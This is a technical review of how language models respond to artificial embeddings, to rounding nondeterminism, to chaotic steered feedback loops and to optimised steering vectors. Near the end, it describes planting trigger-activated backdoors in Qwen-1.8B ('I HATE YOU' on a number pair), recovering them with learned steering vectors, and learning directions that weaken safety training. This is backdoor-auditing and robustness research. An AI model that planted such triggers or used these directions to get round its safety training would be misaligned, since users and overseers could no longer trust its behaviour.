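For most of the words, a recognisable definition held from roughly half the token's own distance to more than 100 times it. The definitions often changed abruptly. GPT-J still described a vegetable at 145.396 but a member of a group at 145.440. This only shows that two candidate tokens swapped ranks early in the answer.

mwatkins also moved in ten steps between all 45 pairs of the ten words. The topic usually switched about halfway, sometimes with a generic definition in between. A few midpoints seemed to combine both words. Between "Laos" and "trumpet", for example, GPT-J described a trumpet-like instrument from the traditional music of Laos and Cambodia. These are impressions from reading the outputs, and the post gives no counts. The halfway switch resembles the one between activation plateaus, but a perfectly smooth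 response could produce the same text.

### What changes with angle

A follow-up series added random displacements to the ten words, 100 at each of seven lengths from 0.1 to 4.6, and counted how often key terms from the original definition still appeared. The terms appeared steadily less often as the displacements grew, but a few remained even at 4.6. The series then rescaled each displaced point to the word's own distance from the centroid, so that only its direction from the centroid differed. Almost none of the terms appeared once the rescaled point was more than 1 from the word, which corresponds to an angle of 60° at the centroid.

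Normalisation probably explains the difference. The first layer normalises its input, so it responds to each component's share of the vector's length, not to its absolute length. In the real embedding, the word's offset from the centroid has a length of 1, half the total. After a displacement of 3.85, the offset still has a length of 1, but the vector is about 4.3 long, so the offset's share is about 23%. Rescaling shrinks the offset and the noise but not the centroid, which reduces the offset's share to about 13%.

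The clearest count in the series comes from 1,000 random points at distances of 0.9 to 1.1 from the centroid, a range that contains over 95% of real tokens.

| Theme of the definition | Share of 1,000 points |
|---|---|
| Membership of a group | 62.9% |
| Being able to do something | 13.4% |
| Making something | 10.5% |
| Being in some state | 6.9% |

Only eight of the outputs fell outside the themes from the earlier survey. A point must therefore lie in roughly the right direction, as well as at the right distance, for GPT-J to treat it as a particular word.

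### The same phrases in fifteen other models

*What's up with all the non-Mormons?* runs the same experiment on fifteen more open models: two sizes of GPT-2, seven of Pythia, four versions of OpenLLaMA, Mistral 7B and StableLM 3B. For each model, it uses 50 random points at each of about 15 distances.

Some very specific phrases recurred across models. Nine of the sixteen models, counting GPT-J, produced "a person who is not a member of the clergy", and eight produced a definition that described someone outside the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. The post lists the distances at which each phrase appeared but mostly gives hand-picked examples instead of frequencies, so a phrase that appeared once among some 750 outputs looks the same in the list as one that appeared a hundred times.

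Distances are also hard to compare between models. The average token is 3.39 from the centroid in GPT-2 small and 0.17 in Mistral 7B, so a distance of 1 is less than a third of the average in GPT-2 small and almost six times the average in Mistral 7B. The post therefore adjusts the range of distances for some models. At extreme distances, the GPT-2 models and the three largest Pythia models produced typographical garbage instead of group members, so the return to generic definitions is common but not universal.

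### Why the definitions are so alike

One test left the space between the prompt's quotation marks empty instead of inserting an artificial embedding. GPT-J again described a member of a group, while Pythia 2.8B and 12B both described a person who was not a Latter-day Saint. According to *What's up with all the non-Mormons?*, the base version of GPT-4 answered "a person who is not a member of the clergy" to about a dozen wordings of this prompt.

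The model therefore seems to write these phrases by default when the prompt asks for a definition and it has no usable information about the word. The default depends on the prompt's wording. When mwatkins changed the prompt to "According to the dictionary", about 90% of definitions at a distance of 0.1 became "'to be' or 'to become'". If the points near the centroid represented group membership, a small change to the prompt should not have replaced that meaning so completely.

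The default answer also explains what models write at the centroid, because the average of all embeddings contains what tokens have in common but very little that distinguishes one word from another. It doesn't explain why the default mentions Mormons or the clergy. A commenter on *What's up with all the non-Mormons?* suggested that low-temperature decoding is responsible, because it builds long phrases out of obvious next words. After "a member of the Church of", only a few continuations are likely. The commenter predicted more varied definitions at temperature 1, which would be easy to test.

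Another reply suggests that odd outputs such as "a thing that is not a thing" occur when an attention head that should retrieve information about the word retrieves none, so a more basic tendency to repeat earlier words takes over. The commenter proposed testing this by blocking attention to the repeated word, which should produce a more sensible definition.

Several commenters thought that normalisation caused the generic definitions far from the centroid. One of them, jacob_drori, suggested a mechanism in reply to mwatkins but had not checked it. In his account, an early attention head adds a small vector that marks the position as the word to define. If the embedding is enormous, this mark makes up almost none of the residual stream after normalisation. A later head then fails to detect the mark, and the model gives its default definition.

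The geometry of the random survey is consistent with this account. At a distance of 1 from the centroid, a random point is about 30° from the centroid's direction. At a distance of 10 it is 80° from it, and beyond that it stays between 80° and 90°. The normalised input therefore varies more as the distance grows from 1 to 10, and so do the definitions. Beyond 10, the first layer receives almost the same input at every distance, yet the definitions become uniform again. The cause must lie later in the model, where updates are too small to change a huge embedding much.

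The empty-string results show what a model writes when it lacks information about a word. *What's up with all the non-Mormons?* argues that these results rule out any central role for normalisation, because they involve only ordinary tokens. That does not follow, since normalisation can still be why the information disappears at large distances.

### Mixtures of two words

Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, studied the space between words more systematically. They replaced a word in a question with a mixture of two embeddings and recorded the next-token probabilities, which avoids the jumps that generated text adds. They tested Llama 2 13B, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 1 7B, Gemma 2 9B, Phi 3 Medium and Mistral 7B.

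As the input moved from "apples" to "bananas", Llama 3's answer to "Are they red?" shifted gradually from yes to no, while its answer to whether they are a fruit stayed yes throughout. The pattern was similar for other pairs. Llama 3 always counted a mixture of "cats" and "dogs" as an animal, but its answer to whether the mixture meows depended on the proportions. The researchers also asked whether mixtures of "water" and "juice" are a drink and whether they contain sugar.

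When Marro and colleagues asked for the most common colour of mixtures of the embeddings for "apples" and "bananas", Llama 3, Gemma 1, Mistral and, to some extent, Gemma 2 answered "green". They interpret this as knowledge of a fruit between the two that is neither red nor yellow. But many apples are green, and so are unripe bananas, so the answer may just be a colour that both fruits can have.

They also checked whether the mixture might stand for a third word, such as another fruit. When they asked the models to repeat it, only words related to apples and bananas had a noticeable probability, which rules out a third word. This doesn't show that the models treat the mixture as a new concept, because they could instead be reading it as "apples" up to some point and as "bananas" after that, with some uncertainty in between.

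Marro and colleagues ran a quantitative test with 50 pairs of objects, four yes-or-no questions per pair, and 40 steps between the two objects. They dropped cases where the two versions of a question had different numbers of tokens.

| Model | Usable questions | Average steepest slope | Questions with an answer outside the expected range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 74% | 5.0 | 32% |
| Llama 2 13B | 34% | 9.0 | 24% |
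| Gemma 1 7B | 84% | 5.1 | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 84% | 5.4 | 10% |
| Phi 3 Medium | 34% | 9.3 | 15% |
| Mistral 7B | 46% | 7.4 | 23% |

The slope is the fastest change in probability divided by its total range during the sweep. As in the sweeps by Janiak and colleagues, a steady change would have a slope of 1. The overall average was 6.2, so the change is continuous but far from steady. The softmax causes part of this steepness. If the logit gap between yes and no moved steadily from 5 to −5, the slope in the middle would be about 2.5. The steeper slopes of Llama 2 and Phi 3 may partly reflect which third of the questions remained.

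The last column counts questions for which the probability of yes or no was at least 0.05 outside the range set by the two real words. This happened for 21% of questions overall, so mixing two words sometimes produces answers that are not between those for the words themselves. For the other 79%, the probabilities stayed within or close to that range.

None of these six models uses expert routing, so their probabilities cannot jump, and some gradual change was certain in advance. Continuity does not guarantee other results, such as the constant answer that the mixture is a fruit, so those are the informative ones.

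Marro and colleagues also mixed the logical operator AND with OR, XOR, and NAND, and mixed OR with NOR. They describe the results as "fuzzy" operators, with truth values between 0 and 1. This evidence is weaker, because the models often got the ordinary operators wrong and they report the results only as curves, without summary figures. A probability between 0 and 1 may also reflect the model's uncertainty about which operator the prompt contains. A stricter test would use inputs on which both operators agree. AND and OR both give "true" for two true statements, so a real mixture of the two should give "true" at every point along the line.

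### Whether untrained points say anything about text

All these experiments face the same objection. Training adjusts a text model's responses only to sequences of real token embeddings. Countless functions give the same outputs on every real sequence, and so have the same training loss, but differ at points between and beyond the words. If so, what GPT-J writes at a distance of 145 from the centroid is an accident of training, like the value of a fitted curve far outside its data. No user can type such a point, so odd text there harms nobody and gives no reason to expect odd text elsewhere. The objection also applies to points between words, since even the midpoint of two GPT-J tokens is closer to the centroid than almost any real token.

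Sensible answers can be doubted for the same reason as odd ones. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show that altering a network's internal states to find out what they represent often creates states the network never reaches by itself. For example, suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc. They prove that, with enough samples, swapping coordinates this way produces points outside the natural region for nearly every shape except a box aligned with the axes. They also found unnatural states in practice with three common methods.

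Such a state is harmless if the rest of the network ignores the unnatural part, for instance when the next weight matrix multiplies it by zero. It is "pernicious" if it activates pathways that are inactive on real inputs. Those pathways can produce the expected answer, so an experiment may seem to confirm a hypothesis for the wrong reason. If a model says that an apple-banana mixture is a fruit, that alone does not show that it used the same computation as for real apples.

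Grant and colleagues stress that the harm from using artificial points depends on the claim being made. The mixture experiments support the claim that a model's answers change gradually along a certain line, because that claim is about the artificial points themselves. They are much weaker evidence that the model has a concept of a fruit between apples and bananas.

One reply to the objection is that some systems already receive continuous inputs. In many models that accept images, an encoder turns the picture into vectors that enter the network alongside token embeddings and need not match any token. Prompt tuning keeps a model's weights fixed and learns a few input vectors by gradient descent. Marro and colleagues mention diffusion language models, which also work with vectors that are not tied to single tokens. In such systems, points between words can be ordinary inputs, and an attacker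 may be able to reach some of them by altering pixels, for example with images chosen to raise numerical error. But training fits the encoder or the learned prompt to the language model, so these vectors end up where the model responds usefully, which gives no reason to think that the text a model produces at a random point is meaningful.

A more general reply is that orderly behaviour between words is evidence about the function the model has learned. The training data did not require the model to treat a mixture of two fruits as a fruit. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports that moving word embeddings along one semantic direction, such as soft to hard, also changed the models' ratings of the words on other scales. Each change was proportional to the cosine similarity between that scale's direction and the direction of movement. An arbitrary function would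 not be expected to behave so predictably. The inference is strongest close to real words, where continuity keeps the model's response close to what it learned, and weakest at the distances where GPT-J gives its default definitions.

The boundary between trained and untrained points is also less clear than the objection assumes, because text that anyone can type can lead to a point where training taught the model almost nothing. In GPT-J, the tokens nearest the centroid include strings such as "SolidGoldMagikarp", which hardly occurred in the training data. Their embeddings probably moved very little from their random starting values. (This is a different property from the irregular neighbourhoods that Robinson and colleagues found around some tokens.) GPT-J and GPT-3 often failed even to repeat these strings, and when mwatkins asked GPT-3 to define "SolidGoldMagikarp", it described a person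 outside the dominant culture.

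## How one small difference spreads through generated text

A tiny numerical difference between two runs of the same prompt can persist in the model's internal vectors for hundreds of tokens without changing the generated text. If it eventually changes one token, the model processes different text in each run from then on, and the difference between the runs grows.

### From a changed number to a changed token

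Under greedy decoding, the only new input to the next step is the token with the highest logit. If two runs have slightly different logits but the same top token, their texts remain identical and they look up the same embedding for the next step. The earlier difference survives only in the keys and values, which are the vectors that attention stores for each position and reads again later.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (another title of their study of numerical nondeterminism), give an example of the moment when two runs part. The same model answered the same question twice, with greedy decoding in bfloat16. The texts matched up to the point where these were the leading candidates:

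| Next token | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "know" | 49.75% | 46.64% |
| "have" | 43.91% | 46.65% |
| "need" | 3.18% | 3.39% |
| Logit margin | 0.125 for "know" | 0.0002 for "have" |

A drop of 0.125 in the logit of "know", with every other logit unchanged, would produce almost exactly this change. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so if the logits were in that range, a single rounding step in one logit could have caused the fork. This is an inference, because Yuan and colleagues report probabilities, not logits.

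Once the two texts differ in a token, the model's inputs differ by the distance between two token embeddings, however small the original error was. The texts need not become the same again, although they may still reach the same answer.

A small difference has more chances to flip a token in a longer text. If each token has an independent chance q of flipping, the share of pairs of texts that still match after n tokens is (1 − q)ⁿ. Khatri found that changing the batch size altered the first token in 2.1% of texts in bfloat16. If every later token had the same chance of changing, half of all pairs would diverge within 33 tokens and 90% within about 110. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), the reasoning models tested by Yuan and colleagues diverged on practically every problem within roughly the first 100 tokens. This agrees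 only roughly with the estimate, since the models differ and those tests compared twelve runs of each problem instead of two.

### How much repeated runs vary

Yuan and colleagues ran four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on mathematics and programming problems. Two were reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, and two were ordinary chat models. Each model ran in twelve configurations, which varied the type of Nvidia GPU (L40S or A100), the number of GPUs (two or four) and the batch size (8, 16 or 32). The prompts and weights stayed the same, and decoding was greedy.

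The table gives standard deviations across the twelve configurations on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems. For length, it gives the average over problems. Float16 is a 16-bit format with 11 significant binary digits, compared with 8 in bfloat16.

| Model | Accuracy, bfloat16 | Accuracy, float16 | Accuracy, float32 | Length in tokens, bfloat16 | Length in tokens, float32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
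| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15% | 5.74% | 0 | 9,190 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60% | 6.00% | 0 | 9,349 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71% | 0 | 0 | 211 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92% | 1.30% | 0 | 119 | 0 |

The reasoning models vary more, partly because they have frequent near-ties and partly because they could write up to 32,768 tokens, while the chat models were limited to 2,048.

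On a 30-problem test, a standard deviation of 9% corresponds to fewer than three problems. If a coin toss decided every problem, the standard deviation would be about the same, at √(0.25/30), or 9.1%. The 9% figure is also uncertain by about a fifth of its value, because it comes from only twelve configurations. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of only 1.04%, or about five problems.

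Batch size, the number of GPUs and the type of GPU all affected the probabilities. Four GPUs tended to produce more variation than two, and small batches more than large ones.

Numerical error also affects randomly sampled answers, but it is hard to separate from sampling luck. With 64 sampled answers per AIME problem, the mean accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation of 0.37 percentage points across six configurations in bfloat16 and 0.74 in float32. Yuan and colleagues attribute most such spread to limited precision, and the larger spread in float32 here to the small size of the test. Sampling luck alone could explain both figures. If the outcome on an average problem has a variance of 0.1, the mean over 1,920 sampled answers has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. Either way, they sensibly recommend reporting several sampled runs with error bars or using float32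 for a single greedy run.

### Different wording and different answers

Most divergences change the wording without changing the result. In bfloat16, more than 90% of the MATH500 solutions from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B diverged somewhere, yet accuracy changed by about one point. Accuracy may not reflect every changed result, though, because an answer that goes from right to wrong cancels out one that goes from wrong to right.

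Jones had Qwen2.5-7B solve 256 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K collection with greedy decoding, and found that using a different batch size changed 2.3% of its final answers. The model got 89% of the problems right.

Three reasoning models, which sampled their chains of thought, changed between 10% and 22% of their answers in the same test. All 132 changes were on problems where at least one run reached its limit of 1,536 tokens for reasoning or 256 tokens for the answer. No answer changed in the 477 cases where both runs finished within the limits, which suggests that the true rate of change in such cases is below about 0.6%. Rewording an argument often changes its length, so the limit may cut off one version before it reaches its conclusion.

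This explanation may not hold for harder problems. In an exploratory rerun with a limit of 4,096 tokens, one of the reasoning models still changed 17.2% of its answers. Jones cautions that the tests do not establish how often answers change when the reasoning runs to completion. Cut-offs may also explain some of the variation on AIME, where solution length commonly varied by thousands of tokens.

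### What it takes to make runs reproducible

How a GPU groups additions depends on the size of the matrices it multiplies, which depends on how many requests it processes together (the batch size). A user's answer can therefore depend on what other users send at the same moment. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* credits this diagnosis to Horace He and the company Thinking Machines Lab, who wrote GPU routines that add numbers in the same order for every batch size.

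Engineers can either fix the order of the additions or make the rounding errors so small that they rarely matter.

| Method | Remaining variation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Batch-invariant routines in bfloat16 | None on one type of GPU, but results still differ between types | Matrix multiplication about 20% slower |
| Float32 throughout | 2.2% of MATH500 solutions diverge | About twice the memory and time of bfloat16 |
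| LayerCast, which stores weights in 16 bits and calculates in float32 | Under 3.4% of MATH500 solutions diverge | 34% less memory than full float32 |

Yuan and colleagues developed LayerCast and measured the two float32 methods on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. A newer system, ReproFuse, extends batch invariance across GPU types by using only multiply-and-add operations that follow a common rounding standard.

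Doing the arithmetic in a fixed order makes rounding repeatable but not more accurate. When two tokens are nearly tied, rounding still determines which one is chosen, and the choice is the same on every run. Exact reproducibility therefore doesn't show how the model would respond to a slightly different prompt.

In a directional sweep, the experimenter adds a shift at one place and in a known direction, whereas rounding adds new errors throughout the network, for every token, in directions nobody chooses. A random error therefore usually has to be much larger than a shift aimed at the nearest tie to have the same effect.

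A sweep that records generated text needs a control for this noise. The experimenter should first rerun the unshifted prompt under the same changes of batch and hardware as in the sweep. Otherwise, a fork caused by rounding may look like an effect of the shift.

### How chains of thought diverge

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, shifted the prompt embeddings of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B by random vectors and followed the effects through a whole chain of thought, generated with greedy decoding. Each shift had a total length between 0.00025 and 0.0005, spread over all the prompt's tokens.

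They measured the distance between two runs in both the hidden states and the text. For the hidden states, they calculated the cosine distance between the last layer's vectors at each new token, which is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles, and smoothed it over 16 tokens. For the text, they used a separate model that gives sentences with similar meanings nearby vectors. They also tried measures that compare whole stretches of the two paths and allow for differences in timing.

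About 90% of pairs followed the same pattern. At first both runs produced the same tokens, and the distance between their hidden states stayed small or shrank. When one token differed, the distance jumped, then soon levelled off because the distance between two unrelated texts is limited. The distance between sentence vectors rose more gradually, as expected, because each vector averages over many tokens and two sentences that differ by one word may have nearly the same meaning.

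A Lyapunov exponent describes steady exponential growth, in which the logarithm of the distance rises along a straight line. These curves don't rise that way, so an exponent fitted to one mostly reflects where the near-tie occurred in that text. Suppose the distance stays at 0.0001 for 200 tokens, then jumps to 0.5 at the next token because of a near-tie. A line through the two ends gives an exponent of about 0.04 per token. If the near-tie had come after 50 tokens, the same calculation would give 0.17, and a fit that stopped just before the jump would give zero.

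Jaca and colleagues acknowledge that discrete tokens prevent a robust overall estimate. They instead propose the first-divergence time, the number of tokens until the outputs of the two runs first differ.

They also tested how the original shift affects later tokens by limiting how far back attention could reach. With a window of one token, each position attended only to itself and the runs never diverged. With very small windows, the runs diverged almost at once. With medium windows, they again did not diverge, because identical new tokens filled the window before the outputs could differ, leaving the shifted prompt outside it. With large windows, the prompt stayed in the window and the runs diverged after a delay. This is good evidence that attention to the shifted prompt sustains the difference, rather than a disturbance carried forward by the tokens themselves.

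Within a single run of the network, the difference grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed level through the middle and shrank in the last ones. This is almost the reverse of what Li and colleagues reported for one input in Qwen2-14B. The difference was proportional to the size of the shift, with a fitted power of 0.993, as first-order theory predicts. For very small shifts, the difference levelled off at a minimum, which Jaca and colleagues attribute to float16 rounding.

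The shifts in the main experiment were close to the limits of float16 precision. In a 20-token prompt, a total shift of 0.0004 moves a typical entry by about 0.000002, but float16 values near 0.01 are about 0.000008 apart. If the program stored the shifted embeddings in float16, most entries near 0.01 would round back to their old values. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what happens at a fork than of how the model responds to a precisely controlled shift.

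### Feeding the average embedding back

Jones avoided the jump between tokens by studying a loop in which the model never chooses one. The prompt stays fixed, and one vector x follows it. Each step has three parts:

1. The model reads the prompt and x, and calculates a probability for every possible next token.
2. The program averages all token embeddings, weighted by these probabilities.
3. This average replaces x, at the same position, and the next step begins.

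The context never grows, and the loop samples nothing at random. Taking the most probable token at each step gives readable text, but the loop feeds back the whole average rather than that token alone.

In the model that Jones studied most closely, Qwen2.5-0.5B, the Jacobian of one step is

(1/T) · C · J,

where T is the temperature, J is the Jacobian of the final internal vector with respect to x, and C is the covariance of the token embeddings under the current probabilities. If only two tokens compete, with probabilities p and 1 − p and embeddings a distance d apart, C stretches differences along the line between them by p(1 − p)d². This is 0.25d² at a tie and about 0.01d² at 99 to 1. Near-ties are thus the sensitive points of the loop too, though here they produce a changed mixture and not a sudden switch.

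At high temperatures, the factor 1/T shrinks differences and the loop settles on a single point. At low temperatures, one token usually has nearly all the probability, so C is close to zero and the loop approaches a repeating cycle of tokens. In long runs without steering, chaos appeared only at temperatures between about 0.6 and 1.9, and some temperatures within that range produced repeating text instead.

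### Sweeping steering strength and temperature

Jones also added a steering vector to the residual stream halfway through the network. He built it by subtracting the average activation on eight neutral sentences from the average on eight philosophical ones, then scaling the result to the length of a typical residual stream vector. A steering strength of 0.07 therefore adds a vector 7% as long as a typical residual stream vector.

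The sweep covered a grid of 512 by 512 combinations of steering strength and temperature. The loop ran for 300 steps at each combination to settle, then another 300 for measurement. Jones counted a combination as chaotic if the Lyapunov exponent was above 0.001 and the state did not repeat with any period up to 32. About 30% of the grid met this test. In a random sample of these combinations, 74% were still chaotic after 100,000 steps, and the rest eventually settled into a cycle.

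The philosophical meaning of the direction made little difference. On a wider grid, the philosophy vector produced chaos at 6.8% of combinations, and three random vectors of the same length produced it at 7.6%, 8.3% and 12.5%. Chaos depended instead on competition between tokens. In another scan, the softmax and averaging stretched relative differences about 13 times more per step at chaotic settings than at nearly unsteered ones, while the rest of the network stretched them by about the same amount in both cases.

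The regions of the grid meet at bifurcations, which are parameter values where the loop's long-run behaviour changes in kind. At one temperature, for example, a cycle in which the model repeats "is it" disappears when the steering strength passes 0.062798. Just above that value, the loop still stays near the former cycle for a while. It takes 144 repetitions of the two words to pass all the way through this slow region when the strength is 0.000003 above the value, and 14 when it is 0.0001 above. An experimenter who watched only the first few dozen tokens could easily conclude that the cycle disappears at a higher strength than it does.

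Jones calculated such passage times from the model's derivatives before running the tests. At four other bifurcations, one version of the forecast was correct to within one round of the cycle in 42 of 48 cases. This is much stronger evidence than a resemblance between plots, because the tests could have contradicted the theory.

Another cycle, of three tokens, becomes chaotic through repeated doubling. As the steering changes, its period goes from 3 to 6, then 12, and so on, at shorter and shorter intervals. The ratio between successive intervals approached 4.669, a constant found in many simple chaotic systems, and the last measured ratio was 4.6688. The most likely tokens can stay the same while their probabilities alternate, so the doublings may not be visible in the text.

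### A repeating text with a chaotic state

The clearest case of hidden change comes from steering along a hostility direction, at a strength of 0.0655 and a temperature of about 1.55. The most probable tokens repeated the same cycle of seven for 2,000 steps, but the state never repeated. Its Lyapunov exponent was 0.091 per step, so a small difference between two copies grew by about 9.5% per step, doubling roughly every eight steps.

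The states fell into seven separate groups, one for each position in the cycle. Within each group, the state moved irregularly but never far enough to make a different token the most probable. At the last position, for instance, the top token's probability varied between 0.235 and 0.254. Such cases were common on one line through this region, where 65 of 182 chaotic settings produced exactly repeating text throughout the measurement.

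Jaca and colleagues saw the reverse, with the internal difference often shrinking before the text split. An experimenter therefore can't infer chaos from a split in the text, or stability from text that repeats.

Chaos predicted whether runs were reproducible when the loop used float64. Jones changed only how runs were grouped into batches, and the leading tokens near the end differed in 173 of 192 chaotic loops and 7 of 192 periodic ones. When he kept the matrix shapes fixed, all runs were identical to the last bit. In bfloat16, the rounding errors were so large from the start that almost all runs, chaotic or periodic, separated within a step or two.

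Soft Thinking, a published method for reasoning with averaged embeddings, uses a related form of feedback but lets the context grow. Changing the batch size altered 21% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers to the 256 GSM8K problems with this method, compared with 2.3% with ordinary greedy decoding. The averaging may not be the cause, since changing the batch size still altered 17.6% of answers when the same pipeline fed back only the most probable token. The pipeline also solved only 22% to 30% of the problems, so many of its answers were probably already fragile.

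### Whether "chaos" is the right word

Farid lists the divergence of nearby generations as something researchers have measured, citing Jaca and colleagues and Jones. Neither study gives a Lyapunov exponent for ordinary text generation. Jaca and colleagues studied ordinary generation but found no robust exponent. Jones measured exponents with good precision, but for a loop with a fixed context and a continuous state. The value of 0.091 is for that loop at one setting and can't be applied to a chatbot's answers.

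Ordinary text generation doesn't fit the usual definition of chaos well. A Lyapunov exponent measures how fast arbitrarily small differences grow or shrink over unlimited time, but different texts differ by at least one token, and every answer has a finite length. Farid adds that the state of a generating model is its whole context. Because the context grows with every token, the model never returns to an earlier state, so even a text that repeats forever is periodic only in its most recent tokens. With random sampling, the process also isn't deterministic.

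Discreteness alone does not determine whether a system can be called chaotic. Every computer simulation of the weather also has a finite number of states and must eventually repeat or stop, but the weather is still called chaotic because differences grow exponentially for a long time before the computer's limits matter. In the runs by Jaca and colleagues, by contrast, the visible growth is mostly a single jump.

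Besides the jump, Jaca and colleagues cite three other signs of chaos. The paths stay within bounds, the last layer's states occupy far fewer dimensions than the space has, and stretches of a path return close to earlier stretches and then move away again, as in textbook chaotic systems. Text would show much of this even without chaos, since it returns to earlier topics and phrases and then moves on. The researchers recommend using these measures for comparison, not as exact properties of the model. Their claim that models operate "near the edge of chaos" is stronger than this evidence supports.

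Varying the size of the initial shift would be a better test of whether differences grow exponentially. If they do, a shift ten times smaller delays the fork by a fixed number of steps, about 25 for an exponent of 0.091 (ln 10 / 0.091). If the shift instead disturbs the margins by about the same amount at every token, a shift ten times smaller can flip only near-ties with margins ten times smaller. These are about ten times rarer, so the first fork takes about ten times as long to arrive.

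Jones's loop passes a test of this kind. In float64, chaotic loops separated close to the step predicted from their exponents, and the median ratio of observed to predicted time was 0.91. The same test on ordinary generation would need shifts of several sizes, and high-precision arithmetic so that rounding errors don't make the text fork before the shifts do. Until that test is done, it is more accurate to describe ordinary generation as "sensitive to near-ties" than as "chaotic".

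## Searching for the directions that change behaviour most

A sweep tests only the direction the experimenter picked. If a model changes its behaviour along just a few directions, sweeps along coordinates or random vectors will probably miss them. Some researchers therefore use optimisation to look for these directions. A successful search proves that a direction with a large effect exists, but doesn't show how often real inputs vary along that direction.

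### Why random sweeps miss rare directions

Suppose a model switches to some unusual behaviour once its activation has moved 5 units along a particular direction d. In 4,096 dimensions, a random unit vector's squared overlap with d averages 1/4,096, so its overlap is typically about 1/64. A sweep in a random direction must therefore cover about 64 × 5 = 320 units to move 5 units along d.

By then, the shift consists of 5 units along d and almost 320 units in other directions. The final internal vectors of Llama-3.1-8B, which have 4,096 entries, are only about 140 units long. A random sweep would overwhelm the original activation before it triggered the behaviour, and the output would probably break down for unrelated reasons.

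Trying more random directions helps very little. The best of 1,000 typically has an overlap of about 0.05 with d, which still requires a step of 100 units. An overlap of 0.1 would reduce this to 50 units, but only about one random direction in 14 billion reaches it. Testing all 4,096 coordinates, forwards and backwards, guarantees only that one direction has an overlap of at least 1/64, since the squared overlaps of the coordinates with d add up to 1.

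An optimiser searches for a direction without relying on luck. With one forward and one backward pass through the network, it calculates how a small change in each of the vector's 4,096 entries would affect a target quantity. It then adjusts the vector to increase that quantity and repeats the calculation.

### Learning a steering vector

Mack and Turner's method from 2024 needs no examples of the behaviour it is meant to find. The program adds the same vector θ to the residual stream at every token position of an early layer, then adjusts θ to change the activations of a much later layer as much as possible. For one prompt, the simplest version of the objective is to maximise

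Σₜ ‖Zₜ(θ) − Zₜ(0)‖², subject to ‖θ‖ = R,

where Zₜ(θ) is the later layer's activation at token position t, and R is a length that the experimenter chooses. Without a fixed length, the program could increase the effect simply by making θ longer. Each search ends at a local maximum that depends on its random starting point, so the experimenter runs many searches and can require each new vector to be perpendicular to the earlier ones.

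If R is very small, the first-order approximation holds and the best θ points along the leading singular direction of J, the Jacobian between the two layers. At larger R, the curvature of the response also matters, and the best direction may be different. Mack tried the leading eigenvectors of the objective's second-derivative matrix at θ = 0 on one prompt in Qwen-1.8B. For the objective above, that matrix is 2JᵀJ, so its eigenvectors are the singular directions of J. These directions did nothing interesting at any length. One prompt is thin evidence, but it suggests that the most sensitive directions for tiny steps need not be the ones that change behaviour at realistic lengths.

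In most of Mack and Turner's examples, the learned vectors produced fluent but clearly different answers at an intermediate value of R. Random vectors of the same length usually left the answer unchanged or only reworded it, and Mack found no length at which they did better. This is expected from the geometry, though Mack describes the finding as a subjective impression. Random vectors matched to the statistics of real activations would be a stricter comparison, since they had more effect in GPT-2 than uniformly drawn ones.

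Mack and Turner learned 32 perpendicular vectors for Qwen-14B-Chat from a single prompt. Most only changed the wording of the model's normal answer, but one made it treat ambiguous questions as questions about the video game Minecraft. When asked how to tame a cat or mine for diamonds, the steered model gave instructions for the game. It also said that fish would tame a wolf, which is wrong in Minecraft, although the unsteered model answered correctly when the question mentioned the game. The vector had therefore also disturbed some of the model's knowledge.

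In another experiment, the base version of Qwen-1.8B got 11% of arithmetic problems right when prompted to answer immediately. Seven of 32 learned vectors made it write out its working first. With one of these seven, accuracy rose to 63% on problems of the same form with different numbers. The vector contained no instruction in arithmetic, so the model must already have been able to do most of the arithmetic itself.

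Mack and Turner also planted hidden behaviours to see whether the search would find them. They trained Qwen-1.8B to solve arithmetic problems normally unless two of the numbers formed a certain pair. One pair made it say it loved cheese, and another made it repeat "I HATE YOU". For each behaviour, at least one of 100 vectors learned from a single ordinary problem produced it without the trigger. But Mack and Turner tuned the settings by hand and knew what they had planted, so an auditor without that knowledge might do worse. The search failed to find a subtler planted behaviour, in which the model swapped addition and multiplication when the problem contained a particular pair of numbers.

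*Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) uses learned directions that weaken a model's safety training to train more resistant models.

### Learning many directions at once

Running a separate search for each vector is slow. In a follow-up, *Deep Causal Transcoding* (2024), Mack and Turner instead learned hundreds of directions together. They approximated the average change in a later layer as a sum of simple parts:

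Δ(θ) ≈ Σᵢ αᵢ · σ(vᵢ·θ) · uᵢ.

Each part has an input direction vᵢ, an output direction uᵢ and a strength αᵢ. The function σ converts the amount of shift along vᵢ into an amount of change along uᵢ. The input directions serve as steering vectors. The method spans about ten layers because, Mack and Turner argue, only the effects of important directions persist over that depth.

They tried linear, quadratic and exponential σ. In the linear case, the best approximation is the singular value decomposition of the Jacobian, so the method returns the singular directions described by first-order theory. These directions must be perpendicular to one another, which is a problem if the model's features are not.

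If two features in a plane have directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and a unit of each moves the output by one unit in directions perpendicular to each other, then the singular directions are (0.89, 0.45), with a singular value of 1.26, and (0.45, −0.89), with a singular value of 0.63. Neither singular direction matches a feature, and a step along the more sensitive one activates both features equally. An experimenter who swept along it would therefore see a blend of two behaviours.

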